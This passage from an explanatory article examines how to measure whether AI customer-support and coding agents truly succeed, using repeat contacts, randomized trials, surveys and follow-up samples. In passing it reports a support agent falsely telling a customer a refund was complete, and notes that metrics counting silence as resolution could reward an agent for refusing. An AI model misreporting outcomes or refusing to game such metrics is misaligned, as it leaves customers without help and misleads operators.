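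However, the new agent's advantage is smaller after five days than after two. Between the second and fifth days, another 10.9% of its conversations led to a return, compared with 8.6% of the old bot's. Some failures may have taken longer to become apparent. More of the old bot's returns had also happened by the second day, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the new agent's rate was higher even among customers who had not yet come back (about 15% against 13%). Some customers may also have been following correct advice. Under a rule in T-Tech's documentation, a customer's status updates within 96 hours of meeting the programme's requirements. A customer who heard this from the agent and saw no update would have good reason to write again on the fourth or fifth day.

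Stoianov and colleagues do not define repeat contact, so it is also unclear whether a return had to concern the same problem. Nor do they say which channels the measure covers or which conversations form the denominator. In the old bot's arm, staff spent an average of 110 seconds per conversation and 134 per customer, which implies about 1.22 conversations per customer if both averages cover the same conversations. At that rate, at most 18% of the counted conversations could have been followed by another counted one. The reported repeat contact rate is already 25.6% after 24 hours, so the measure probably includes contacts outside the referral conversations in the test, perhaps about other subjects.

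Random assignment should make unrelated contacts about equally common in both arms, so they would inflate both rates without creating a gap between them. But the same calculation gives about 1.29 conversations per customer for the new agent, slightly more than for the old bot, which is hard to reconcile with fewer returns.

Subtracting the return rate from the share of conversations that closed without a human (80.8% − 39.8% = 41%) gives the share of problems the agent solved only if every return followed a conversation that closed without a human and everyone who stayed away had got what they needed. Some returns surely came from customers who had spoken to staff. If both rates cover all conversations, the share that closed without a human and led to no return within five days could be from 41.0% to 60.2% for the new agent, and from 20.6% to 57.3% for the old bot. Those ranges overlap, so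 we can't tell from the two published rates which system did better on the combined measure. We could tell if we had a count of returns among the conversations that closed without a human, but we still wouldn't know how many of the customers who stayed away had been helped.

Changes in repeat contact are harder to detect in smaller tests. Airbnb tried a new version of its support agent on 1,346 users, with 1,328 others as a control group. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects on contact rates were only "directional", meaning not statistically significant. With groups of that size and a return rate near 40%, a difference of less than about four percentage points is hard to tell from chance, and T-Tech's five-day difference was 2.9 points.

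### Estimating the failures that never return

Repeat contacts can narrow the estimate for agent A, which had 300 confirmed successes and 500 silent leavers in 1,000 conversations. Suppose 146 of the silent leavers come back within the window. An operator who counts the other 354 as successes reports a success rate of (300 + 354) / 1,000, or 65.4%.

That is too generous if some people with unsolved problems never return. Let *u* be the number of silent leavers whose problem was not solved. If 60% of them come back, and so do 5% of those whose problem was solved (to double-check, for instance), then

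146 = 0.60*u* + 0.05 × (500 − *u*)

which gives *u* = 220. The other 280 silent leavers got what they needed, and true success is (300 + 280) / 1,000, or 58%.

This is the same correction used for a classifier's mistakes, with a return as the test for failure. But nobody can get the 60% from the log, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Share of unsolved cases that return | Unsolved among the 500 | True success |
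|---|---|---|
| 100% | 127 | 67.3% |
| 80% | 161 | 63.9% |
| 60% | 220 | 58.0% |
| 40% | 346 | 45.4% |
| 30% | 484 | 31.6% |

The 5% affects the estimate less. Setting it to zero would lower the estimate from 58% to 55.7%, and doubling it would raise the estimate to 60.8%.

Even without the 60%, the returns lower the highest possible success rate from 80% to about 67%. That maximum assumes every unsatisfied customer came back, which would still mean 127 of the silent leavers had an unsolved problem. The returns are much less informative about the lowest possible rate, because people who give up for good don't show up in the return count.

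This can make a bad experience look like an improvement. Suppose agent A keeps solving the same problems, but customers lose faith in it and only 30% of those with unsolved problems return. Returns fall from 146 to 80. The simple method now gives a success rate of 72%, and an operator who corrects it with last year's 60% return rate gets 70%, although true success is still 58%.

The share who return presumably varies widely between businesses. Someone missing $2,000 from a bank account will keep trying, but someone with a faulty $5 voucher may not. People who can easily go elsewhere, such as shoppers, may also return less often than people who can't, such as taxpayers. An operator therefore can't safely rely on the 60% from someone else's study, and has to find out what happened to some of its own customers who stayed away.

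### Self-service and the number of calls

An operator can avoid some of the matching problems by counting contacts across all channels and checking whether the total falls when people start using self-service. Research from before AI agents shows why the total may not fall.

In *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, Kumar and Telang (2012) studied a US health insurer whose customers could use a website or phone human staff. The usual argument for such websites was that serving a customer online costs about a tenth as much as serving one by phone. Kumar and Telang pointed out that a website could either reduce or increase calls. Customers who find an answer online may not need to call, but some of the extensive information they see about their policies and claims may raise questions they would not otherwise have had. Banks have seen both effects. Customers who took up online banking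 used cash machines and automated phone lines less, but branches and call centres more.

An AI agent could generate calls in the same way. If it correctly explains that a policy does not cover a treatment, the customer may well phone to dispute the decision. So a rise or fall in calls does not establish whether the agent is solving problems.

Comparing the calls of people who use self-service with those of people who don't is also an unreliable shortcut. *An Information Stock Model of Customer Behavior in Multichannel Customer Support Services* (2012) found that customers differ widely in how readily they use the web, and sorted them broadly into "web seekers" and "web avoiders". If web avoiders phone more often anyway, a website will appear to prevent calls that its users would never have made.

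### What later happens to coding agents' work

Agents that write software leave a much better public record. A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge into their code or reject. Many open-source projects are hosted on GitHub, where anyone can see the outcome of each pull request.

Many rejected pull requests from AI coding agents close without an explanation. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents, 71.5% of which maintainers merged. They sampled 600 of the rejected ones and found that 228 (38%) had closed without meaningful human involvement. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that 64.1% of rejections had no explanation. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 38.8% of rejections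 of security-related pull requests had no explanation and another 12.3% closed after inactivity.

Measuring an agent by its merged pull requests counts a maintainer's silence as failure, even though the maintainer may never have opened the proposal. This is no better justified than counting a customer's silence as success, as customer-service software often does. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, concludes that merges and rejections alone are not enough to judge an agent. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite research in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

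Their own study deals with accepted work, and its close counterpart to a repeat contact is a later pull request that fixes the first one within 30 days. They excluded merges without a full 30 days of data, which left 4,505 by agents. In 22.9% of these, a later fix touched at least one of the same files. Human annotators and a language-model judge then checked whether each fix repaired the specific change the agent had made. Counting only the fixes that did so removed four-fifths of the apparent failures and lowered the rate to 4.5%.

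Within the same projects, the odds of needing a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. The 4.5% leaves out unnoticed bugs, later repairs and repairs made in other files, so it is not a failure rate.

Other researchers follow individual lines of code and record when someone changes or deletes them. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, did this in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, treating the different reasons for changing a line as competing events. Developers changed agents' lines about as often as people's overall, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for agents' lines. Most changes to code add features or tidy it up, so counting every change as a sign of failure would have hidden this difference.

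The difference may not be real, though. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' lines of code lasted somewhat longer than people's when each pull request had equal weight, and that the reasons for changing them were similar. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), analysed the same code in 88 ways and also applied Xia and Miller's design to it. Agents' code had a lower rate of correction than people's when keywords determined which changes were corrective (a hazard ratio of 0.68) and a higher rate when language models did the labelling (1.37), but neither result was statistically significant.

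Rahman and colleagues also show how the choice of window can mislead. For Devin, an agent to which developers delegate whole tasks, the hazard ratio across projects was 0.90, which suggests that its lines last slightly longer than people's. When the researchers included only code with at least eight months of follow-up, the ratio rose to 1.70, which suggests the opposite. The ratio rose because the requirement excluded recent work, including one pull request that contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, few of which anyone ever changed. With the same pull requests excluded but only 150 days of follow-up, the ratio was 1.72, so the longer follow-up did not cause the rise. Support operators can make the same mistake when they compare a seven-day return rate with a 30-day one, because the 30-day rate leaves out the newest conversations. The comparison is fair only if both rates cover the same conversations.

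## Experiments: comparing everyone who was assigned to an agent

A randomized experiment can include customers who give up for good, whom a count of repeat contacts misses. The operator randomly assigns each customer to one of two agents, then finds out how every customer fared, including those who stopped replying after one message. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison because it groups people by the agent the experimenter intended them to have, whatever they did afterwards.

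### Counting from the moment of assignment

We could not tell from the log whether agent A, which contains 80% of its conversations, is better than agent B, which contains 70%. Suppose a shop owes refunds to 2,000 customers who write to it, and it randomly assigns 1,000 to each agent. After 30 days, its payment records show that 620 of A's customers and 680 of B's have received their refunds. B is ahead by six percentage points, with a 95% interval of about two to ten. The payment records include customers who left silently, so the shop doesn't have to guess how many of them were satisfied.

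This comparison works because random assignment gives both groups about the same mix of patient and impatient people and of easy and hard requests. T-Tech randomized its customers in the same way, but it tracked repeat contacts rather than solved problems.

The experiment still does not measure either agent's true success rate, because some of A's 620 customers may have got their refund by phoning staff after the agent failed. The six points are the difference between the combined results of agent and staff in each group.

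The comparison can also go wrong if the analyst drops people after assigning them. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial of a sales agent called Javo on 100 shopping, travel and service websites. Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo and does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed, so the design is more useful here than the results. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an agent built on GPT-5.2, to the site's own staff (on 20 of the sites) or to no agent. The main outcome was revenue per visitor, minus refunds and cancellations, counting the nine in ten visitors who never wrote to anyone.

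By this measure, Javo raised revenue by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%) and by 16.9% compared with the GPT-5.2 agent. The GPT-5.2 agent therefore appears to have cut revenue by about 6% compared with no agent, a surprisingly large loss given that only 8% of visitors wrote to it.

The two AI agents can safely be compared using only the visitors who wrote. Both agents had the same chat window and greeting, and visitors decided whether to write before seeing any of the model's output, so the model could not affect who wrote. The shares who wrote were almost identical (8.07% and 8.06%). Comparing Javo with human staff this way is unsafe because visitors could see which one was on offer, and only 5.80% wrote to staff. Among people who wrote, 11.26% bought something or became a sales lead with Javo and 11.20% with staff, but the two groups may be different kinds of people.

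A support operator can therefore do well by assigning customers at the last moment before the two agents could behave differently, such as when a customer sends the first message. Assigning every website visitor is also valid, but it dilutes the effect. If 8% of visitors use the agent, a ten-point difference among them is a 0.8-point difference among all visitors, which takes roughly 150 times as many people to detect.

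### Randomizing users, chats or workers

Randomizing users, so that each user always gets the same agent, keeps one agent's failures from affecting the other's results, as long as the operator can recognise users when they return. Software can easily pick an agent at random for each new chat instead, but a customer whom agent A fails on Monday may then meet agent B on Tuesday. If that customer closes their account on Wednesday, the analyst cannot attribute the loss to either agent.

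The groups can still affect each other. If both agents hand over to the same staff and A hands over more often, B's customers will wait longer too. Tannenbaum's trial had this problem on hotel sites, where a room sold to a visitor in one group was no longer available to the other groups. The plan was to repeat the analysis without the sold-out dates.

When a change affects how staff work, experimenters often randomize the workers instead. In early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested an AI assistant for its support staff (Ni, Wang and colleagues, *Generative AI in Action*, 2026). The 5,940 workers in the test handled about 2.56 million chats. Chats handled by the same worker tend to resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent chats would. Customers rated only about 15% of the chats.

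Customers reached these workers only after using a chatbot and asking for human support, so anyone who gave up before asking was in neither group. An experiment accounts for people who leave after assignment, but not for those who left before it.

### When one group answers surveys more often

Ratings and surveys bring the silent leavers back as a problem, because an experiment can randomize who gets which agent but not who answers.

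Suppose an operator assigns 1,000 customers to an old agent and 1,000 to a new one, then sends everyone a survey. With the old agent, 150 people answer and 90 of them (60%) say it solved their problem. With the new agent, 200 answer and 130 (65%) say so. The 50 extra respondents in the new agent's group may be unusually happy or angry, so the five-point difference may be misleading.

Trimming bounds (Lee, 2009) show how much this could matter. The analyst assumes that everyone who would answer after using the old agent would also answer after using the new one. Then 150 of the new agent's 200 respondents are comparable with the old agent's 150, and the other 50 would not have answered if they had used the old agent. Nobody knows which 50 these are, so the analyst calculates the result once without the 50 most favorable answers and once without the 50 least favorable.

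- If all the extras reported success, 80 of the remaining 150 did too, or 53%.
- If all the extras reported failure, 130 of the remaining 150 reported success, or 87%.

The effect of the new agent is therefore between a loss of 7 points and a gain of 27. Even this range covers only people who would answer whichever group they were in, so it leaves out the 800 or more customers in each group who did not answer.

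Tannenbaum planned to use the same method to compare Javo with human staff. The published writing rates allow only a rough version, because Javo's rate covers all 100 sites and the staff's covers only 20. About 28% of the people who wrote to Javo would be extras. The purchase rate among the comparable visitors could then be anywhere from zero, if the extras made all the purchases, to 15.7%, if they made none. The staff's rate of 11.20% is well inside that range, so the near-tie between Javo and staff could hide a large difference in either direction.

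Equal response rates do not guarantee a fair comparison either. Even if 15% respond in both groups, one agent might lead its happiest customers to answer and the other its angriest. Analysts can give more weight to answers from types of people who rarely respond, as Tannenbaum also planned, but this corrects only for recorded characteristics.

### The Taobao experiment

The most detailed published experiment on an AI agent in customer support comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats handled by 647 workers in August 2024. For the first two weeks, people handled every chat. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers each supervised an AI agent, which took the standard requests that Alibaba classed as eligible for AI. These workers handled their other chats themselves,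 while the 345 workers in the control group handled all of theirs themselves.

Customers rated 17% of the chats, giving an average of 3.57 out of 5. After 43% of chats, the customer contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. The researchers compared how each worker's results changed in mid-August with how the control group's changed.

| Effect of introducing the AI agent | All chats | Eligible for AI | Not eligible |
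|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats | 100% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Duration | −3.2% | −16.8% | −1.8% |
| Repeat contact (points) | +0.3 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Rating (points out of 5) | +0.055 | −0.412 | +0.091 |

All three changes in duration are statistically significant, as are the changes in rating for eligible and ineligible chats. None of the changes in repeat contact is statistically significant.

For the eligible chats, the evidence is too weak for Wang and colleagues to conclude that the agent did not materially affect whether customers' issues were eventually resolved. The 95% interval around the 2.3-point estimate runs from about −0.6 to +5.2, so the data are consistent with either no rise in repeat contact or a sizeable one. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the estimate was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

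Ineligible chats, which people handled in both groups, improved slightly, seemingly because workers with an AI agent had more attention to spare. They switched away from these chats less often. Randomizing chats would not have revealed this effect, because the same workers would have handled both groups of chats.

The researchers then divided the AI agent's chats into four types. In 44%, a monitoring algorithm escalated the chat because the request was beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation). In 9%, it escalated the chat because it detected frustration or doubt (an emotional escalation). In 12%, the supervising worker stepped in unprompted, and in 35%, the agent finished alone. The next table compares each type with similar chats that people in the control group handled from start to finish. An asterisk marks changes in repeat contact and rating that are significant at the 5%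 level.

| Type of AI chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact (points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 | −0.007 |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | +6.0* | −0.928* |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 | −0.524* |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 | −0.858* |

(Wang and colleagues read coefficients on a logarithmic scale directly as percentages. That barely matters for the 16.8% above, which should be 15.5%, but they give the fall in unescalated chats as 64.6% when it is about 48%. The second table uses converted figures.)

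These results come from matching rather than random assignment. For each AI chat, the researchers looked for a human-handled chat with similar characteristics, such as the type of problem, the customer's history and the mood of the first message. But they sorted the AI chats by what happened later. An AI chat counts as unescalated only if neither the algorithm nor the supervisor detected a reason to intervene, whereas its human-handled match could have gone badly. This favours the AI agent in the last row and disadvantages it in the comparison for emotional escalations, which consist entirely of chats where trouble had become visible.

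The matching may affect the results. Weighted by the number of chats, the four changes in repeat contact average about +0.1 points, compared with +2.3 in the randomized comparison. Chance could explain the gap, but the randomized figure is more trustworthy.

### Communication style or giving up

A resolution rate would count the unescalated chats as the agent's successes, but customers rated them almost a point lower than similar chats with people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's communication style because repeat contact did not rise. But customers who got no solution and gave up would also lower the ratings without raising repeat contact.

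An example in the researchers' appendix shows how that could happen. A customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. The customer kept asking, and a worker took over, found that a service fee was missing from the refund, and refunded it. If the customer had left after the agent's answer, the chat would have been recorded as unescalated, with no repeat contact and perhaps a low rating.

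We can estimate how many such cases it would take. Suppose human workers leave half of these problems unsolved, and that 80% of customers with an unsolved problem come back, as do 6% of those with a solved problem. The repeat contact rate is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 6% = 43%, which is the average across Taobao. Suppose also that customers with a solved problem give ratings three points higher than customers with an unsolved one.

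| | Human workers | AI agent, some hidden failures | AI agent, hidden failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems unsolved | 50% | 60% | 79% |
| Share of those customers who return | 80% | 68% | 53% |
| Repeat contact | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Fall in rating from unsolved problems | | 0.30 | 0.86 |

If customers giving up explained the whole fall in ratings, the agent would have left 29 more problems in every hundred unsolved, and far fewer of the affected customers would have returned. That is hard to believe, because nearly three-quarters of the unescalated chats were about payments, and people who are missing money have good reason to try again. So the agent's style, or a dislike of dealing with a machine, probably explains much of the fall. But ten extra failures in every hundred would account for about a third of the fall and leave repeat contact unchanged. The published data cannot rule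 out a deterioration that serious.

The ratings may also be biased, because customers rated only 1,208 of the 7,748 chats in this comparison, AI and human together. Wang and colleagues show that response rates were similar in the two groups of workers, but only for all chats combined. A drop in the response rate from 17% to 10% in eligible chats would have lowered the overall rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Unusually angry customers could therefore make up a larger share of the AI agent's ratings than of the human workers', which would exaggerate the fall in ratings.

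Records of whether each customer's payment or refund eventually went through would help settle the matter, because they would include the customers who gave up.

### Repayments after calls by AI and by people

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used records of this kind from a Chinese online lender to study its phone calls to people who were late in repaying loans. The AI caller followed scripts in a synthetic voice, and the data run from 2021 to 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well current agents perform. The caller was also serving the lender rather than solving a problem for the borrower. But the study shows how much more we can learn by measuring an outcome outside the conversation.

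Each month, the lender took a random tenth of the larger debts that were overdue for the second time. The AI called half of these borrowers from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and staff took over on the sixth. Staff called the other half throughout. For a year, the researchers tracked what share of the overdue amount each borrower had repaid. They included borrowers who never picked up, which matters because borrowers answered only about one call in seven.

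| Days after the due date | Shortfall in repayments when AI called first (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.7 |

Staff recovered most of the loss within days, but a small part remained a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment than the other group, 60% of whom missed it. Researchers could not have detected this difference from records of the original calls.

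Choi and colleagues show why a spoken promise to pay, an early sign of success in these calls, is a poor basis for comparing agents. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to make a promise to the AI than to a person. Those who promised the AI were 20 percentage points less likely to pay that day than those who promised a person. The two groups who made promises may have included different kinds of borrowers, so the second gap is not a clean experimental result. Still, it suggests that the same words can be a weaker sign of success with one agent than with another. If that also holds for "OK thanks", two agents with the same confirmed rate could differ in true success.

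An upgrade to the AI caller in 2021 raised the amount collected by the fifth day by about three points. Staff then collected about three points less on the sixth day, because the AI had left them the harder cases. The total hardly changed, so a lender that judged the AI only by what the AI collected would have overestimated the upgrade's benefit.

Even this experiment does not isolate the quality of the conversation. Staff made 29% more calls per day than the AI did, and until April 2022 they were also much more likely to phone a borrower's relatives or colleagues after the first few days. Choi and colleagues find that the AI did worse even on the first day of calls, when neither staff nor the AI phoned relatives or colleagues, and that call timing explains only a small part of the gap.

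Sales are another outcome that can be measured outside the chat. In experiments on an online retail platform, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found that a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with offering no service. Sales with the chatbot did not differ significantly from sales with human replies.

For support agents, such outcomes can be harder to interpret. More refunds may mean that an agent pays people what they are owed or that it gives money away. Fewer cancellations may mean that customers are happier or that the agent makes cancelling difficult. It therefore helps to choose an outcome that is clearly good for the customer, such as receiving the correct refund.

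### Talk of a human and actual handovers

Experiments can also show that a familiar measure tracks the wrong thing. When Airbnb tested a new version of its support agent in early 2026, Zhao and colleagues separately counted replies that sent users to a person after they asked for one and replies that only offered to do so.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that send the user to a person | 5.60% | 3.08% |
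| Replies that offer to connect the user | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Actual handovers to a person | 8.56% | 8.20% |

Staff took over about as often as before, but an operator that measured escalation by searching the agent's replies for mentions of a human would have reported a fall of nearly two-thirds. The measures can differ because a user who asks for a person three times before getting one could produce three such replies but only one handover. An escalation rate should therefore be based on records of staff taking over, not on the agent's wording.

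Zhao and colleagues treat the steady handover rate as evidence that the new version was not keeping people from human help. This evidence is limited because the test was small. If the rate is a share of the roughly 1,300 users in each group, the results are also consistent with a fall of up to 2.5 percentage points, which is more than a quarter of all handovers. The rate could also hold steady while the mix of users who reach a person changes. Persistent users will ask for a person even if the agent doesn't offer one, but hesitant users may leave silently unless it does.

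Over a longer period, with about 139,000 sessions in each group, Airbnb's "self-solve" rate was about 1.8 points higher with the new version. Chance cannot explain a difference that consistent, but the rate covers only sessions where users engaged with the agent. If the new version changed who engaged or how often they came back, the two groups' sessions are not comparable.

### Chance refusals as a natural experiment

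Some logs already contain chance variation that an analyst can use without running an experiment. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse one user's request and fulfill the same request from another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), used this variation in LMSYS and WildChat, the two public collections of chats, to estimate how many users leave because of a refusal.

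In one example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotizes another. The model refused nine times and complied once. Few prompts are repeated word for word, so Kireyev also compared prompts with similar content and similar scores from a tool that flags risky text. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply.

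The main method predicts, for each refused request, how likely the user would have been to continue if the model had complied. For one of the nine refusals above, the prediction was 29% and the user wrote nothing more, so the conversation counts as a shortfall of 0.29. Kireyev averages these differences over all refusals, then corrects the average by checking the same predictions against similar requests that the model granted.

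Thirteen combinations of model and data set had enough cases for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for the content of prompts changed some estimates greatly, because people who make risky requests often stop early whatever the model replies. Users of a model called Koala were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only 3 points less likely when similar prompts were compared.

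The estimates depend on refusals being random once prompt content and risk score are taken into account. They could be wrong if the model reacted to a feature of the prompt that these measures miss, and that feature also made users more likely to leave. Kireyev calculates that in six of the thirteen cases, such a feature would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. The method also works only if the model refuses some prompts and answers similar ones. One version of Llama 2 refused 68% of risky requests, but its refusals were so predictable that there was too little variation to study.

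But sending another message is not a sign of success. Users of GPT-3.5 seemed 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal, although the interval was very wide (−5.9 to +22.2), and 78% of the messages they wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Leaving doesn't prove dissatisfaction either, so the estimates measure only how many more people leave after a refusal.

The size of the effect also depends on the users. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points after a refusal in WildChat's general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky requests. Neither figure would apply to a shop's customers. But if refusals drive customers away too, and the software treats a refusal as an answer, a rule that counts silence after an answer as a resolution could reward an agent for refusing.

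## Surveys and follow-up calls to people who left

Most operators already ask customers for a satisfaction rating, but people who gave up on the agent often don't respond. Staff can instead pick a small random sample of users who left without comment and keep trying to contact them until most have answered. This takes much more work per person but gives a far better estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

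### How a score can rise while service gets worse

*Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) describes a typical survey. At the end of a chat with Samsung's American support service, the employee invited the customer to fill in a survey with five options from "Very Dissatisfied" to "Very Satisfied". Customers who had already closed the window may never have seen it. An operator that has customers' email addresses can send the survey later, which gives people who left early a chance to answer.

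Few people answer surveys. Customers rated 16% of the Samsung chats and 17% of those in the Taobao experiment. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for a survey shown inside an online product.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer are like the people who don't. In general,

respondents' score − everyone's score = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' score − non-respondents' score)

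In an invented case, an operator surveys 1,000 customers each month and 16% respond. The survey's error is then 84% of the gap between customers who respond and those who don't. That gap can change from month to month, which makes trends unreliable.

| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 600 | 500 |
| Dissatisfied customers | 400 | 500 |
| Satisfied customers who answer | 120 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
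| Dissatisfied customers who answer | 80 (20%) | 50 (10%) |
| Satisfied share of respondents | 60% | 67% |

In February, 100 more customers are dissatisfied, yet the score rises by seven points because dissatisfied customers have become half as likely to answer. That could happen if they lose patience sooner and leave before the survey appears. The fall in the overall response rate from 20% to 15% suggests that something has changed, but it doesn't show whose answers are missing.

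### Estimating the missing ratings

Park and colleagues trained a neural network on the 27,057 rated Samsung chats, then used it to predict whether each customer who gave no rating was dissatisfied. Among customers who gave a rating, 20% chose one of the two dissatisfied options. The model predicted that 54.5% of the others were dissatisfied.

This compares real ratings with predictions, and the published accuracy figures imply that the model wrongly flags as dissatisfied about one in five customers who were not. At this level, the model's false alarms and misses happen to nearly cancel out, so the usual correction for a classifier's mistakes barely changes the estimate, giving about 55%.

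However, the correction assumes that the model works equally well on customers who gave no rating. Three people who knew the rating data read 100 chats from these customers, and their verdicts agreed only weakly with the model's, with a kappa of 0.296. If the readers and the model each judged about half of the customers dissatisfied, they agreed on roughly 65% of the chats, whereas the model was 81% accurate on rated chats. The readers' count of dissatisfied customers would have been a more direct estimate, but the paper does not report it.

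*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) covers 8,880 customer contacts with a consumer-goods company, some through an automated chat assistant and some by phone with human staff. Only 537 (6%) came with a rating. Hong and Potteiger used GPT-4.1 to predict the customer's satisfaction from every transcript on a five-point scale. The average prediction was 3.62 for customers who had answered a survey and 2.91 for the rest. Hong and Potteiger work at Dimension Labs, which sells software for analysing customer conversations.

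If the model's predicted ratings are generally too low or too high, that should affect both averages and largely cancel out in the difference. But chats and phone calls may make up different shares of the two groups, which could explain part of the gap. Hong and Potteiger also note that they could check the predictions only for customers who gave ratings. They therefore cannot tell how much of the gap reflects worse service and how much comes from the model predicting differently on transcripts without ratings.

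Their transcripts also show that customers sometimes give high ratings when their problem hasn't been solved. In 44 chats, the customer's rating was at least two points higher than the model's prediction, and 29 of these chats ended with the issue unresolved. In one, the customer's order had arrived without a large bag of the product. The assistant could only record the details, but the customer still rated it five out of five. To measure success, an operator should therefore ask customers whether their problem was solved rather than how satisfied they were.

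*How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) explains that giving more weight to groups that rarely answer can fail, or even add bias, when satisfaction determines who answers. For example, if new customers rarely answer and only the satisfied ones do, giving their answers extra weight makes the score less accurate.

The same paper suggests using the timing of responses to detect and correct the bias, but *Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023) argues that correcting it requires data from non-respondents. Timing can show, for instance, that people who answer late are less happy than those who answer at once. But people who never answer may differ from both groups, so extending the trend to them requires an assumption.

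### Complaints and the "1 in 26" figure

Articles about customer service often repeat that only 1 in 26 dissatisfied customers complains. An operator could estimate the number of dissatisfied users without a survey, by multiplying its complaints by 26, only if that ratio were reliably constant.

The figure is hard to trace to any particular study. A similar statistic, that a dissatisfied customer tells 9 to 15 people, has the same problem. A textbook editor reported in a forum thread, *Is there such a body as the White House Office*, that they had found it in many places, credited to the White House Office of Consumer Affairs, but never with a source.

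According to Agility PR, a public-relations firm, the customer-experience organisation TARP did run a survey for the White House in 1976, and a consultancy called CCMC has worked on a successor since 2003. In the latest edition, CCMC's *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025), 77% of American customers reported a problem with a product or service in the past year. That is the share of customers who had problems, not the share of those customers who complained, so it does not support "1 in 26".

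No single ratio of failures to complaints could hold everywhere. At 26 failures per complaint, an operator that received 50 complaints about 1,000 conversations would have to conclude that 1,300 of them had failed. How readily people complain presumably also depends on what is at stake, as with repeat contacts.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers have two main responses to bad service. They can leave, which he called "exit", or say what is wrong, which he called "voice". Park and colleagues cite earlier marketing research in which many dissatisfied customers left instead of seeking redress. Chat users can leave easily by closing the window. Filling in a survey is a form of voice, so surveys tend to miss the same people as complaint counts.

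### Drawing a follow-up sample

With a follow-up sample, the operator chooses whom to ask, so the estimate depends less on who volunteers. Agent A had 300 confirmed successes and 500 silent leavers in 1,000 conversations. Its operator could contact a sample of the 500 to find out what happened to them.

1. List all 500 silent leavers, once enough time has passed for any failure to show. People without contact details stay on the list, because they may have fared differently from the others.
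2. Put the list in random order and take the first 100. Staff should not replace someone who doesn't answer with the next name, because the sample would then fill up with people who are easy to reach.
3. Try each person several times, at different hours and through different channels.
4. Ask what happened to the problem and who solved it, then check the answer against payment or other records where possible. Only problems that the agent itself solved count.
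5. Count each person in the sample as 500 / 100 = 5 silent leavers.

Suppose the agent had solved the problem for 56 of the 100. They represent 56 × 5 = 280 of the 500 silent leavers, so true success is (300 + 280) / 1,000, or 58%. The 95% margin on either side is

1.96 × (500 / 1,000) × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points

The factor of 500 / 1,000 is there because only half of the conversations ended in silence, which halves the effect of any sampling error.

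The margin shrinks a little more because the operator has checked a fifth of the silent leavers and has to estimate only the rest. A finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the margin by √(1 − 100/500), which reduces it to 4.4 points. This margin applies to these particular 1,000 conversations. The margin for the agent's underlying success rate is about 5.3 points, because another 1,000 conversations would contain a slightly different mix of confirmations and silences.

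An operator can also sample some types of problems more heavily than others if it weights the results to compensate. Suppose 100 silent leavers asked about refunds and 400 about other things, and staff contact 50 from each group. Each person contacted in the refund group then represents 2 people, and each person contacted in the other group represents 8. If the agent solved 20 of the sampled refund problems and 30 of the other sampled problems, the estimated number of solved problems is 20 × 2 + 30 × 8 = 280. Ignoring the weights would give 250.

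### People whom staff cannot reach

Now suppose staff reach only 60 of the 100 people, and the agent had solved the problem for 39 of them. Applying that 65% to all 500 silent leavers gives a true success rate of 62.5%, which is correct only if the agent had also solved the problem for 65% of the 40 people staff could not reach.

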